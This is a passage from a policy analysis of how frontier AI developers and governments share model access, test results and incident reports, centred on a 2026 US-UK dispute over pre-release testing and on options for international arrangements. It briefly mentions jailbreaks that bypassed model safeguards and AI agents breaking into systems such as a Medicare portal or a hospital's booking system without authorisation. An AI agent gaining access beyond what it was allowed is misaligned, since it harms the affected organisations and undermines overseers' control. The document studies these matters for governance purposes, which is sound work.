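The developer should tell the affected organisation before the government, or at the same time, because only that organisation can change its passwords and secure its logs. A regulator can compare cases and compel a reluctant company to explain itself, but it can usually start a few hours later. The developer should tell the government first in two cases. If the same flaw exists in software that many others use, a cyber agency needs to know immediately so that it can arrange a fix before the flaw becomes widely known.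 If the developer has reason to think that someone at the affected organisation was involved, warning the organisation could lead that person to destroy the evidence.

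## When national rules conflict

A developer that sells its models in many countries has to answer to several governments, and one may ask for what another wants withheld. In September 2026, UK AISI wanted to test new American models before their release, but the White House wanted the developers to keep those models from the British testers until US officials had finished their own review.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

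Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to a group of vetted American organisations on 1 September. UK AISI did not get it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before that model came out in June.

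Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. It said publicly that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the omission, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting. They worried about national security and about economic damage if Britain fell behind in access to the best models.

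At about the same time, OpenAI chose differently and let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, cited that test in a letter to a parliamentary committee as evidence that he could still examine models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to hold back their newest models. According to Mint, a senior US official gave two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard, while the British government said that it still worked closely with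 Washington and that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

The claim of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless US officials had already reviewed those models. They may have, since OpenAI took part in a US review of Astra. The published accounts do not give a date for the request, so it is unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on 1 September. Anthropic had reason to be cautious even without a request, because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June.

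The security reason was stronger for some models than for others. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so withholding it from British testers kept it out of Britain. But Kelly reports that the request also affected models the two companies launched on 22 September. Withholding a model from an allied tester protects American systems much less once foreign customers can use it, although testers often receive a more dangerous version with fewer safeguards.

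### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

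On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all of them. It is therefore unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan had lobbied for the change. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

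UK AISI did test another important model before its release that autumn. On 1 December, it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version of the model.

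The network had no human defenders and the models had no cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not be able to do the same. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that some business networks could now be at risk, and told organisations to disconnect any system that did not need internet access. An ally that cannot test a model has to wait for somebody else to warn it of such risks.

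### The export controls of June 2026

The September request had no published legal force, unlike the directive the US government sent Anthropic on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the directive as an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and, on its face, UK AISI's British staff. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

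The letter cited national security but gave no details. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's technical claims come from the party with the most to lose, and the government has not published its evidence.

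*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, less than three weeks later, again without explaining them.

### The legal basis

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Neither that note nor Anthropic's statement identifies the statute or regulation that authorizes the directive. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses.

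The Act's definition of an export covers sending an item out of the country by any means. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If a German engineer in San Francisco reads controlled source code, for example, the law treats the code as exported to Germany.

Model weights fit this scheme fairly well. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to its list of controlled technology. That May, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. But the department can act against a single company without a general rule, because its regulations allow it to tell a company by letter that particular exports require a licence. It did this in 2022 with Nvidia's exports of its most advanced chips to China. The June directive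 may have been a letter of this kind, though such letters usually concern particular countries or uses rather than all foreigners.

Sending a model's weights to a laboratory in London would plainly be an export, but it is less clear whether letting someone there use the model over the internet would be. A Londoner who types a question into Fable receives text, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. In 2009, the department advised that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself subject to its export rules. It has separate powers over Americans who support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, but those powers would not obviously cover providing a model to hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

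Anthropic might therefore have had a good argument against the directive, but ignoring the directive would have been risky. A wilful violation of the Act can bring a $1 million fine and up to 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, which leaves a company mainly with claims that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

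A developer can also break the law by restricting too many people. The export regulations do not count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, and employment law protects both groups from discrimination based on citizenship. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle claims that it had imposed unnecessary document checks on permanent residents for export compliance. A developer that denied permanent residents or refugees access to a model because of an informal request could face similar claims. It would have a much better defence if it were following an order that expressly covered them, as the June directive apparently did.

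### Documents, personal data and classified results

The EU can fine a developer for withholding documents, including some that a US agency may consider sensitive. Suppose the NSA gives a developer a report on how the developer's model attacks power stations and asks it not to share the report. The AI Office then asks for all outside evaluations of the model. The EU Code's exception for national security law would probably apply if the report were formally classified, but an official's request would not trigger it.

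More of these disputes are likely. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. US agencies may want to keep some of those reports secret, while the EU Code requires signatories to describe serious incidents to the AI Office.

Foreign secrecy laws do not always excuse a company from handing over information. In 1987, in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*, the US Supreme Court held that an American court could order two French aircraft makers to produce evidence even though French law forbade it. Judges should consider how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and how the outcome would affect each country's interests. The ruling does not bind the EU, but a developer asking the AI Office to accept less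 than it requested should be ready to answer the same questions.

Requests for personal data can create conflicts in either direction, because the GDPR limits disclosure to US agencies and the US Stored Communications Act limits disclosure to foreign governments. Britain and the United States partly resolved this with an agreement, in force since October 2022, that lets each country's police order data directly from the other's companies. The agreement covers only serious crime, so UK AISI could not use it to obtain conversations for a safety study. A developer can usually give a foreign regulator totals and written descriptions of misuse instead.

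Classified findings are harder to handle because the developer may be unable to explain what it is withholding. Only employees with security clearances can read the findings, and they are not allowed to share them with the AI Office or California officials. A colleague who has not seen the findings might write a public report that the cleared employees know is wrong.

American classification generally covers only information that the government produces, owns or controls, so a developer can normally share what it finds in its own tests. It should finish and date those tests before officials brief it on classified results, because it may otherwise struggle to prove that a warning to another regulator came from its own work. If the classified result is worse than the developer's own, its cleared staff should ask the agency to approve a sentence about it that people without clearance may read.

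Governments can also exchange secrets directly. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have shared intelligence since the 1940s, and the EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007.

### A procedure for the developer

The hypothetical California developer still plans its release for 3 May 2027. It has agreed to give UK AISI access on 5 April. On 1 April, a White House official calls and asks it to delay that access until the US review ends, which will now be on 19 April. The developer could respond in five steps.

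**1. Map the duties.** The developer lists what each government wants, on what basis, and what would happen if it refused.

| Who wants what | Basis | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| White House: no access for UK AISI before 19 April | Request by telephone | No legal penalty, but possible retaliation |
| UK AISI: access from 5 April | Voluntary agreement | Loss of trust, and of a useful test |
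| AI Office: Model Report by 3 May | EU law, through the Code | Possible fine |
| US testers: no disclosure of their results | Confidentiality agreement, or classification | Breach of contract, or a crime |

The table shows that both demands about British testing are voluntary. Despite the delay, the developer must still send the AI Office its report on time.

To distinguish a legal order from a request, the developer asks the official to state in writing the legal authority, the models and people covered, and the end date. News reports are not a reliable guide to this distinction. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models with Britain, while most accounts called it a request. If the official cites no authority, the developer is legally free to refuse.

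A company may still decide to comply with a request, as OpenAI did when the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). That request came two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, and a company that has just seen a rival lose its best products may not feel free to refuse.

**3. The developer could offer a less sensitive substitute.** UK AISI could start on 5 April with the version the public will get, and test the version without safeguards after 19 April. The developer could also run the British tests itself, or propose a joint test with CAISI like the one the two institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. If the White House had issued a legal order against access by foreign nationals, the first option would need a licence, and sharing detailed results might need one too.

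**4. The developer asks the two governments to settle the conflict.** It tells each government which official is responsible in the other and when it needs an answer. The developer should not carry messages between them, because each might suspect it of using the other as an excuse. The breakthrough in October 2026 came after a British minister lobbied the administration.

The deadline depends on the release date. Access from 5 April would give UK AISI 28 days before the 3 May release, but access from 19 April would give it only 14. If the institute needs three weeks, the later start would mean the developer has to postpone the release to 10 May or release the model before testing is finished.

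**5. The developer should record its decision.** The record should cover who asked for what, the legal authority, the substitutes offered and the reason for the final choice. The National Law Review advises companies that use a suspended model to record when they cut off access and which model replaced it, and a developer has at least as much reason to keep records.

Such records can affect the outcome of a case. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company failed to produce some bank records for an American court because Swiss law forbade it. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the company's case over this failure, because the company had tried in good faith to comply and had obtained permission to release more than 190,000 documents. A developer that can show similar efforts will be in a better position than one that simply obeyed the more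 powerful government.

### Whether the home government should go first

There are good reasons for the home government to see a model first. It has legal authority over the developer and usually has to respond if something goes wrong at the company. A few weeks' head start lets it repair its own networks. Each additional group of testers is also another possible source of leaks. Finally, the developer gets a single list of problems to fix before other governments add theirs.

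A delay directly harms an ally, whose hospitals and banks often run the same software as American ones. If the US review uses up the weeks before a release, attackers may get the model before the ally has tested it. The harm extends beyond Britain, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

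Delaying UK AISI's tests also hurts the United States. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI, so a delay makes it more likely that an American product will be released with a flaw.

Allies may also doubt that security is the only motive. British officials saw Anthropic's decision as a possible sign of protectionism. After the June directive, the European Commission warned against measures that discriminate against partners. Outsiders cannot easily tell a security delay from a commercial one when the government does not publish its reasons.

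It therefore seems reasonable to give the home government a short head start, but not an open-ended one. For example, it could have the model to itself for two weeks, then let a trusted allied institute test it on the developer's machines while the home review continues. The allied institute should always get access before the model goes on sale in the institute's country. If US officials need longer, the release should wait too, because letting fewer governments test a dangerous model doesn't make it safer.

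Britain could strengthen its position by making access compulsory, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say would require legislation. A developer could then tell the White House that British law required it to provide access. But if the Commerce Department issued another directive like the one in June, the developer would have to break one country's law or the other's, and might stop selling the model in Britain.

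## Options for an international framework

British testers' access to unreleased American models still depends on the US government's goodwill. A standing arrangement between governments would reduce that dependence. Several arrangements already exist, and so far members of the larger ones have shared less sensitive information.

### Agreements between two institutes

On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum under which their testing institutes would develop common tests, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and consider exchanging staff. By the end of the year, the institutes had jointly tested two models before release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers gave both institutes access, so neither had to pass on a model it had received in confidence.

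Two institutes can agree on exactly who may read a document and where it is kept. There are also fewer people who could leak it than in a larger group. If each institute had a 1% chance of leaking a document in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two institutes and nearly 10% with ten.

Ten institutes would need 45 separate agreements to connect every pair, and neither party to a memorandum can enforce it. If one breaks it, the other can only stop sharing, which does more harm to the side that depends more on the exchange. When the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers, Britain could have responded by withholding its test results, but both countries would then have known less.

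### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China set up its own counterpart in 2025 but is not among them.

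According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), members committed at the first meeting to share, "as appropriate", research findings, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests and technical tools. Under that wording, an institute could share nothing and still meet the commitment.

The members have run at least three joint tests. The first, in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. The second, in early 2025, compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages. A third, later that year, examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

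For the first two tests, the institutes used models whose weights anyone could download, so they did not need a developer's permission or one another's confidential information. They learned mainly how small differences in set-up can change a result, which an institute needs to know before it relies on a foreign counterpart's findings. The tests do not show whether ten governments can keep shared information confidential.

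### What to give the network

Thurnherr's framework is for the British and American institutes, which know more than the others because the leading developers are in their countries. The institutes would start by asking whether sharing an item would build trust, help other institutes do more, or bring them closer to agreement. If so, they would ask two questions about harm:

- Does the item contain sensitive or proprietary information?
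- If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models, or endanger national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the item by default. If either is yes, it withholds the item from the network, though it may still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case. Thurnherr applies the questions as follows.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
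|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early research on safety and evaluation | Reports of cyber incidents at developers |
| Standards for evaluation and for managing risk | Detailed evaluation methods | Test results before a model's release |
| Software for running evaluations | Test results once the model is out | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Risk estimates and forecasts of capabilities | Weights, private datasets and training secrets |

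The framework works well for sharing an evaluation method because it separates the harmless parts from the dangerous ones. Suppose UK AISI has a test of whether an agent can break into a company's network. It could give every member the scoring rules and the software, and it has already released its evaluation software, Inspect, to everyone. The tasks and the techniques for getting a model to do its best at them need more care, because an attacker could use the same techniques. But a foreign institute cannot repeat the test without the tasks and techniques, so UK AISI could instead run the test on a model that the institute chooses.

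Thurnherr would withhold **a dangerous-capability result** from the network until the model is released, since a leak could help commercial rivals or hostile states and make developers less willing to cooperate. After the release, the institutes would decide how much detail to share. Under this rule, UK AISI would have kept its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra from the network until OpenAI released the model, though hospitals and banks in other countries could have used a warning before then. A model that a company uses only internally has no release date, so the network might never receive the result. A short conclusion, such as "completes our hardest network test", would give allies most of what they need to prepare and reveal little to a rival developer. Thurnherr wants later research to split her categories more finely.

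**A flaw in a safeguard** has no category of its own. The nearest is a cyber incident at a developer, which Thurnherr would withhold because a detailed report could help someone steal a model. Under her two questions, a phrasing that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, would also be withheld, since anyone who reads it can use it. The answer may change once the developer has fixed the flaw, but the same phrasing may still work on other companies' models and on downloaded copies of open-weight ones. If the phrasing is withheld, however, the French institute, for example, could not check whether Mistral's models have the flaw. The institute that found the flaw could tell the network which kind of safeguard failed and against what sort of request, and send working examples only to developers that need to fix it. Thurnherr similarly suggests that less detailed accounts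 of cyber incidents could still go to the network.

The ratings are Thurnherr's own judgements, and she calls the framework provisional. She expects it to need revision if, for example, the institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information, because the institutes would then depend less on the companies' goodwill. She also assumes that Britain and the United States both have information to give, but in September 2026 Britain was among those waiting for access.

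### Public reports through the OECD

The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a questionnaire through which companies can report how they apply the code. The questionnaire covers subjects including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

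The OECD publishes companies' answers, so companies leave out anything they consider secret. It does not verify the answers, and a company that does not take part faces no penalty beyond its absence from the website. The main benefit is that a government without its own testing institute can compare how American and Japanese companies answer the same questions. An institute that already has access to the models would learn little from the answers.

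The OECD's common format for AI incidents, also from February 2025, gives countries a shared way to describe incidents so that they can count them together. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, covering such things as the harm, who suffered it and what the AI system was doing. The OECD also defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so countries could use the format for near misses as well.

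A common format for incident reports would not oblige anyone to send them. Governments would have to build it into their own forms, and California's form asks for only four things. Adopting it would still be worthwhile, because a developer could fill in one form for several countries, and officials could see whether an incident in Australia resembled one in Canada.

### The US-China incident channel

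On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of incidents such as security threats. Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* reports that they also agreed to meet again. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits.

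China's account differs in wording from the White House's, as both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", whereas China's State Council called it AI and said "in November". China's commerce ministry added that the first dialogue had taken place under the two countries' mechanism for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using this mechanism gives the dialogue senior officials who already know each other, but it also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue.

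It is unclear whether the November exchange between the US and China took place, as no account of it appears to have been published by early December. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). On 24 November, a commentary by Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the meeting as upcoming and argued that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026).

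Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The reported agreement does not require either country to tell the other anything about an incident.

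The US-China channel for AI incidents also lacked basic rules. In September, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House had given no starting date and that nobody had clarified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. By 17 November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

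Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese agency what OpenAI's did to the Medicare portal, the incident would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold seems better for a first notice, because nobody knows in the first few hours how serious an intrusion will become.

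Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't pass on a warning it never received. China's incident rules, for instance, don't specifically require a developer to report when its agent attacks someone else's network.

Suppose an American developer finds that its agent has entered a Chinese hospital's booking system. A useful alert would give the time, the affected system, the network addresses the agent used, whether it had stopped, and a technical contact. It would leave out the model's design and anything about how to defeat its safeguards. Chinese officials might still wonder whether the intrusion was an accident, since an American intelligence agency caught in the same system could also call it one. The developer's logs would help them decide, but might also reveal how its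 agents work. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is a good precedent for such notices. In April of that year, Sweden detected radiation from the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union had announced it. Five months later, governments adopted the convention, which requires a state to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. China and the United States both joined. The comparison is weaker on detection, because Sweden could measure the radiation itself, whereas Australia might never have found the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

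A hotline also fails if nobody answers it. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Neither government has announced any penalty for ignoring the AI channel. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on Wallstreetcn from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for penalties for failing to report, and for rules on which events to report, how quickly and what to include. It also says the two countries should agree on what counts as a major risk before they discuss anything more complicated.

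### Proposals for a treaty body

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. Researchers have since proposed several versions. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from countries without a certificate. The arrangement resembles the supervision of aviation authorities, and it would limit how many company secrets the organisation had to hold.

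The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a much stricter proposal in 2025. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the threshold in the American state laws, and would monitor computing clusters to enforce the ban. The ban would require much more inspection than a duty to report, because a member that cheated could gain a decisive advantage.

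Supporters of an inspectorate can point to the International Atomic Energy Agency as evidence that states will let an international body see industrial secrets. Most countries declare their nuclear material to the agency, and its inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. The agency must protect commercial secrets. If a country considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, it can have inspectors read the documents on its own premises. An AI inspectorate could read developers' security documents in the same way.

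Inventory checks can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that model weights have been copied. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for roughly what someone would need for a bomb, and stealing that much leaves a gap in the inventory. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts every authorised copy will find nothing missing. Chips are better to count because the same chip can't be in two places. Counting them could reveal that someone has enough computing power for an undeclared training run, but not that a stolen model is running on an ordinary cluster.

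An AI treaty would also be politically harder than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but makes them voluntary for the five nuclear powers it recognises. An AI treaty would have to start with two of those five, the United States and China, because their companies train most of the frontier models. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

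### What aviation and banking add

International rules require the country where an airliner crashes to notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it. Each may send a representative to take part in the investigation, whose purpose is to prevent accidents and not to assign blame. The rules limit the use of evidence such as cockpit recordings for other purposes. The EU also pools reports of less serious events in a central database, without the names of the people involved.

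A rule for AI similar to aviation's would bring together the country where an agent broke in and the country where its developer is based. If one had existed in 2026, Australian investigators could have expected to see OpenAI's logs instead of waiting for a parliamentary hearing. However, an airliner crash is hard to miss, while an agent's break-in may go unnoticed. Aviation authorities can also use a register to ground every aircraft with the same fault, but a register of AI models could not include stolen copies. Sharing information about faults is also safer in aviation, because a description of a cracked wing does not help anyone damage another aircraft, whereas a description of a broken safeguard may be all an attacker needs.

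Banking is probably the closest comparison. About 30 banks matter most to the world's financial system, and the supervisor in a bank's home country knows more about it than foreign supervisors do. Supervisors of an international bank therefore meet in a "college", where the home supervisor shares confidential information with those in other countries where the bank operates. Since 2013, supervisors have also pooled data on the largest banks' exposures at a hub in Basel, Switzerland, under agreed limits on who may see the data. Securities regulators must show that their own law lets them obtain information and keep it confidential before they can join the main international agreement on exchanging evidence.

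Countries could set up a college for each frontier developer, chaired by the home government's institute. The other members would be institutes from countries where the developer sells its models, provided they passed a security check. They could read test results at the home institute or through a secure connection, but not keep copies. A member that leaked information would lose its seat. The college would be more selective than the existing network, and it would give Britain a right to expect the information it now negotiates for.

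Colleges can fail. Supervisors formed one for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in the late 1980s, but the bank had split its business between countries so that no supervisor could see all of it, and it collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud. A frontier developer's business is easier to see in full because the developer has one home country. But bank supervisors can compel a bank to answer, and a foreign supervisor can require it to keep capital in that supervisor's country. CAISI cannot compel a developer to answer, and a foreign institute has no similar power over a developer whose staff and computers are all in California. A college should also never hold model weights, because nobody can recall them once they leak, whereas governments can compensate depositors even if a leak about a bank causes enormous losses.

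### Where governments stand

Britain has made the most ambitious proposal. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" and proposed a leading role for UK AISI. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Common principles could make test results easier to compare, but they would not oblige an American developer to give anyone access to a model.

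Trump repeated his position in Shenzhen in November, saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The same week, he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are compatible if he meant that each country should regulate its own companies. That would allow the incident channel and technical work between institutes, but not an international body with power over American developers.

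The two presidents also described China's position differently. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi instead spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He made the same point in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The commentary in Wallstreetcn goes further by calling for more countries to have a voice, which is closer to Burnham's position than to Trump's.

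The United States and China have little trust in each other. Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but he still thought talks could help each government understand the risks. A channel that carried only incident notices would not require much more trust than such talks.

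### The options compared

The entries in the college and treaty rows are judgements, because the college is a proposal based on an analogy with banking and the treaty row describes a typical proposal.

| Option | Who belongs | What information moves | Who holds it | How it is protected | If a member breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two institutes | Usually two allies | Methods, joint test results, sometimes on unreleased models | Each institute | Terms agreed by the two institutes and the developer | The other side stops sharing |
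| Network of institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Mostly methods and results on open models | Each institute | Members share little that is secret | No formal penalty |
| Hiroshima reports | Companies that volunteer | Public answers about how they manage risk | OECD | Companies leave secrets out | Absence from the website |
| OECD incident format | Any government that adopts it | Descriptions of incidents and hazards | National authorities | National law | No penalty |
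| US-China channel | Two rivals | Alerts about serious incidents | The two governments | Not announced | Not announced |
| College for each developer | Home institute and approved foreign ones | Confidential test results and warnings | Home institute | Reading without copies | Loss of the seat |
| Treaty body | Ideally every country with frontier developers or large clusters | Declarations, audits and inspection findings | International secretariat | Inspection on site, secrecy rules for staff | Trade limits or referral to other states |

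The options need very different amounts of preparation:

- **An agreement between two institutes** needs only two willing governments and a developer that consents. To make it last, each government should promise to give notice and reasons before it interrupts access.
- **The network** already exists. Its next step could be to circulate one short, confidential conclusion about a new model and see whether it stays secret.
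- **Hiroshima reports** need more companies and someone to check the answers. The OECD could start by comparing them with the documents that developers file under the EU and state laws.
- **The OECD incident format** needs a few governments to put its seven mandatory items into their own forms.
- **The US-China channel** needs a staffed office on each side, a threshold, a short standard message and domestic rules that get the facts from developers to the office. The two sides could send a test message before they agree on anything else.
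- **A college** needs a law that lets the home institute obtain information and share it abroad. In the United States, CAISI would need that power from Congress, while a voluntary trial would need one cooperative developer.
- **A treaty body** needs the United States and China to accept inspections, and a reliable way to count chips. In the United States, a formal treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator took part.
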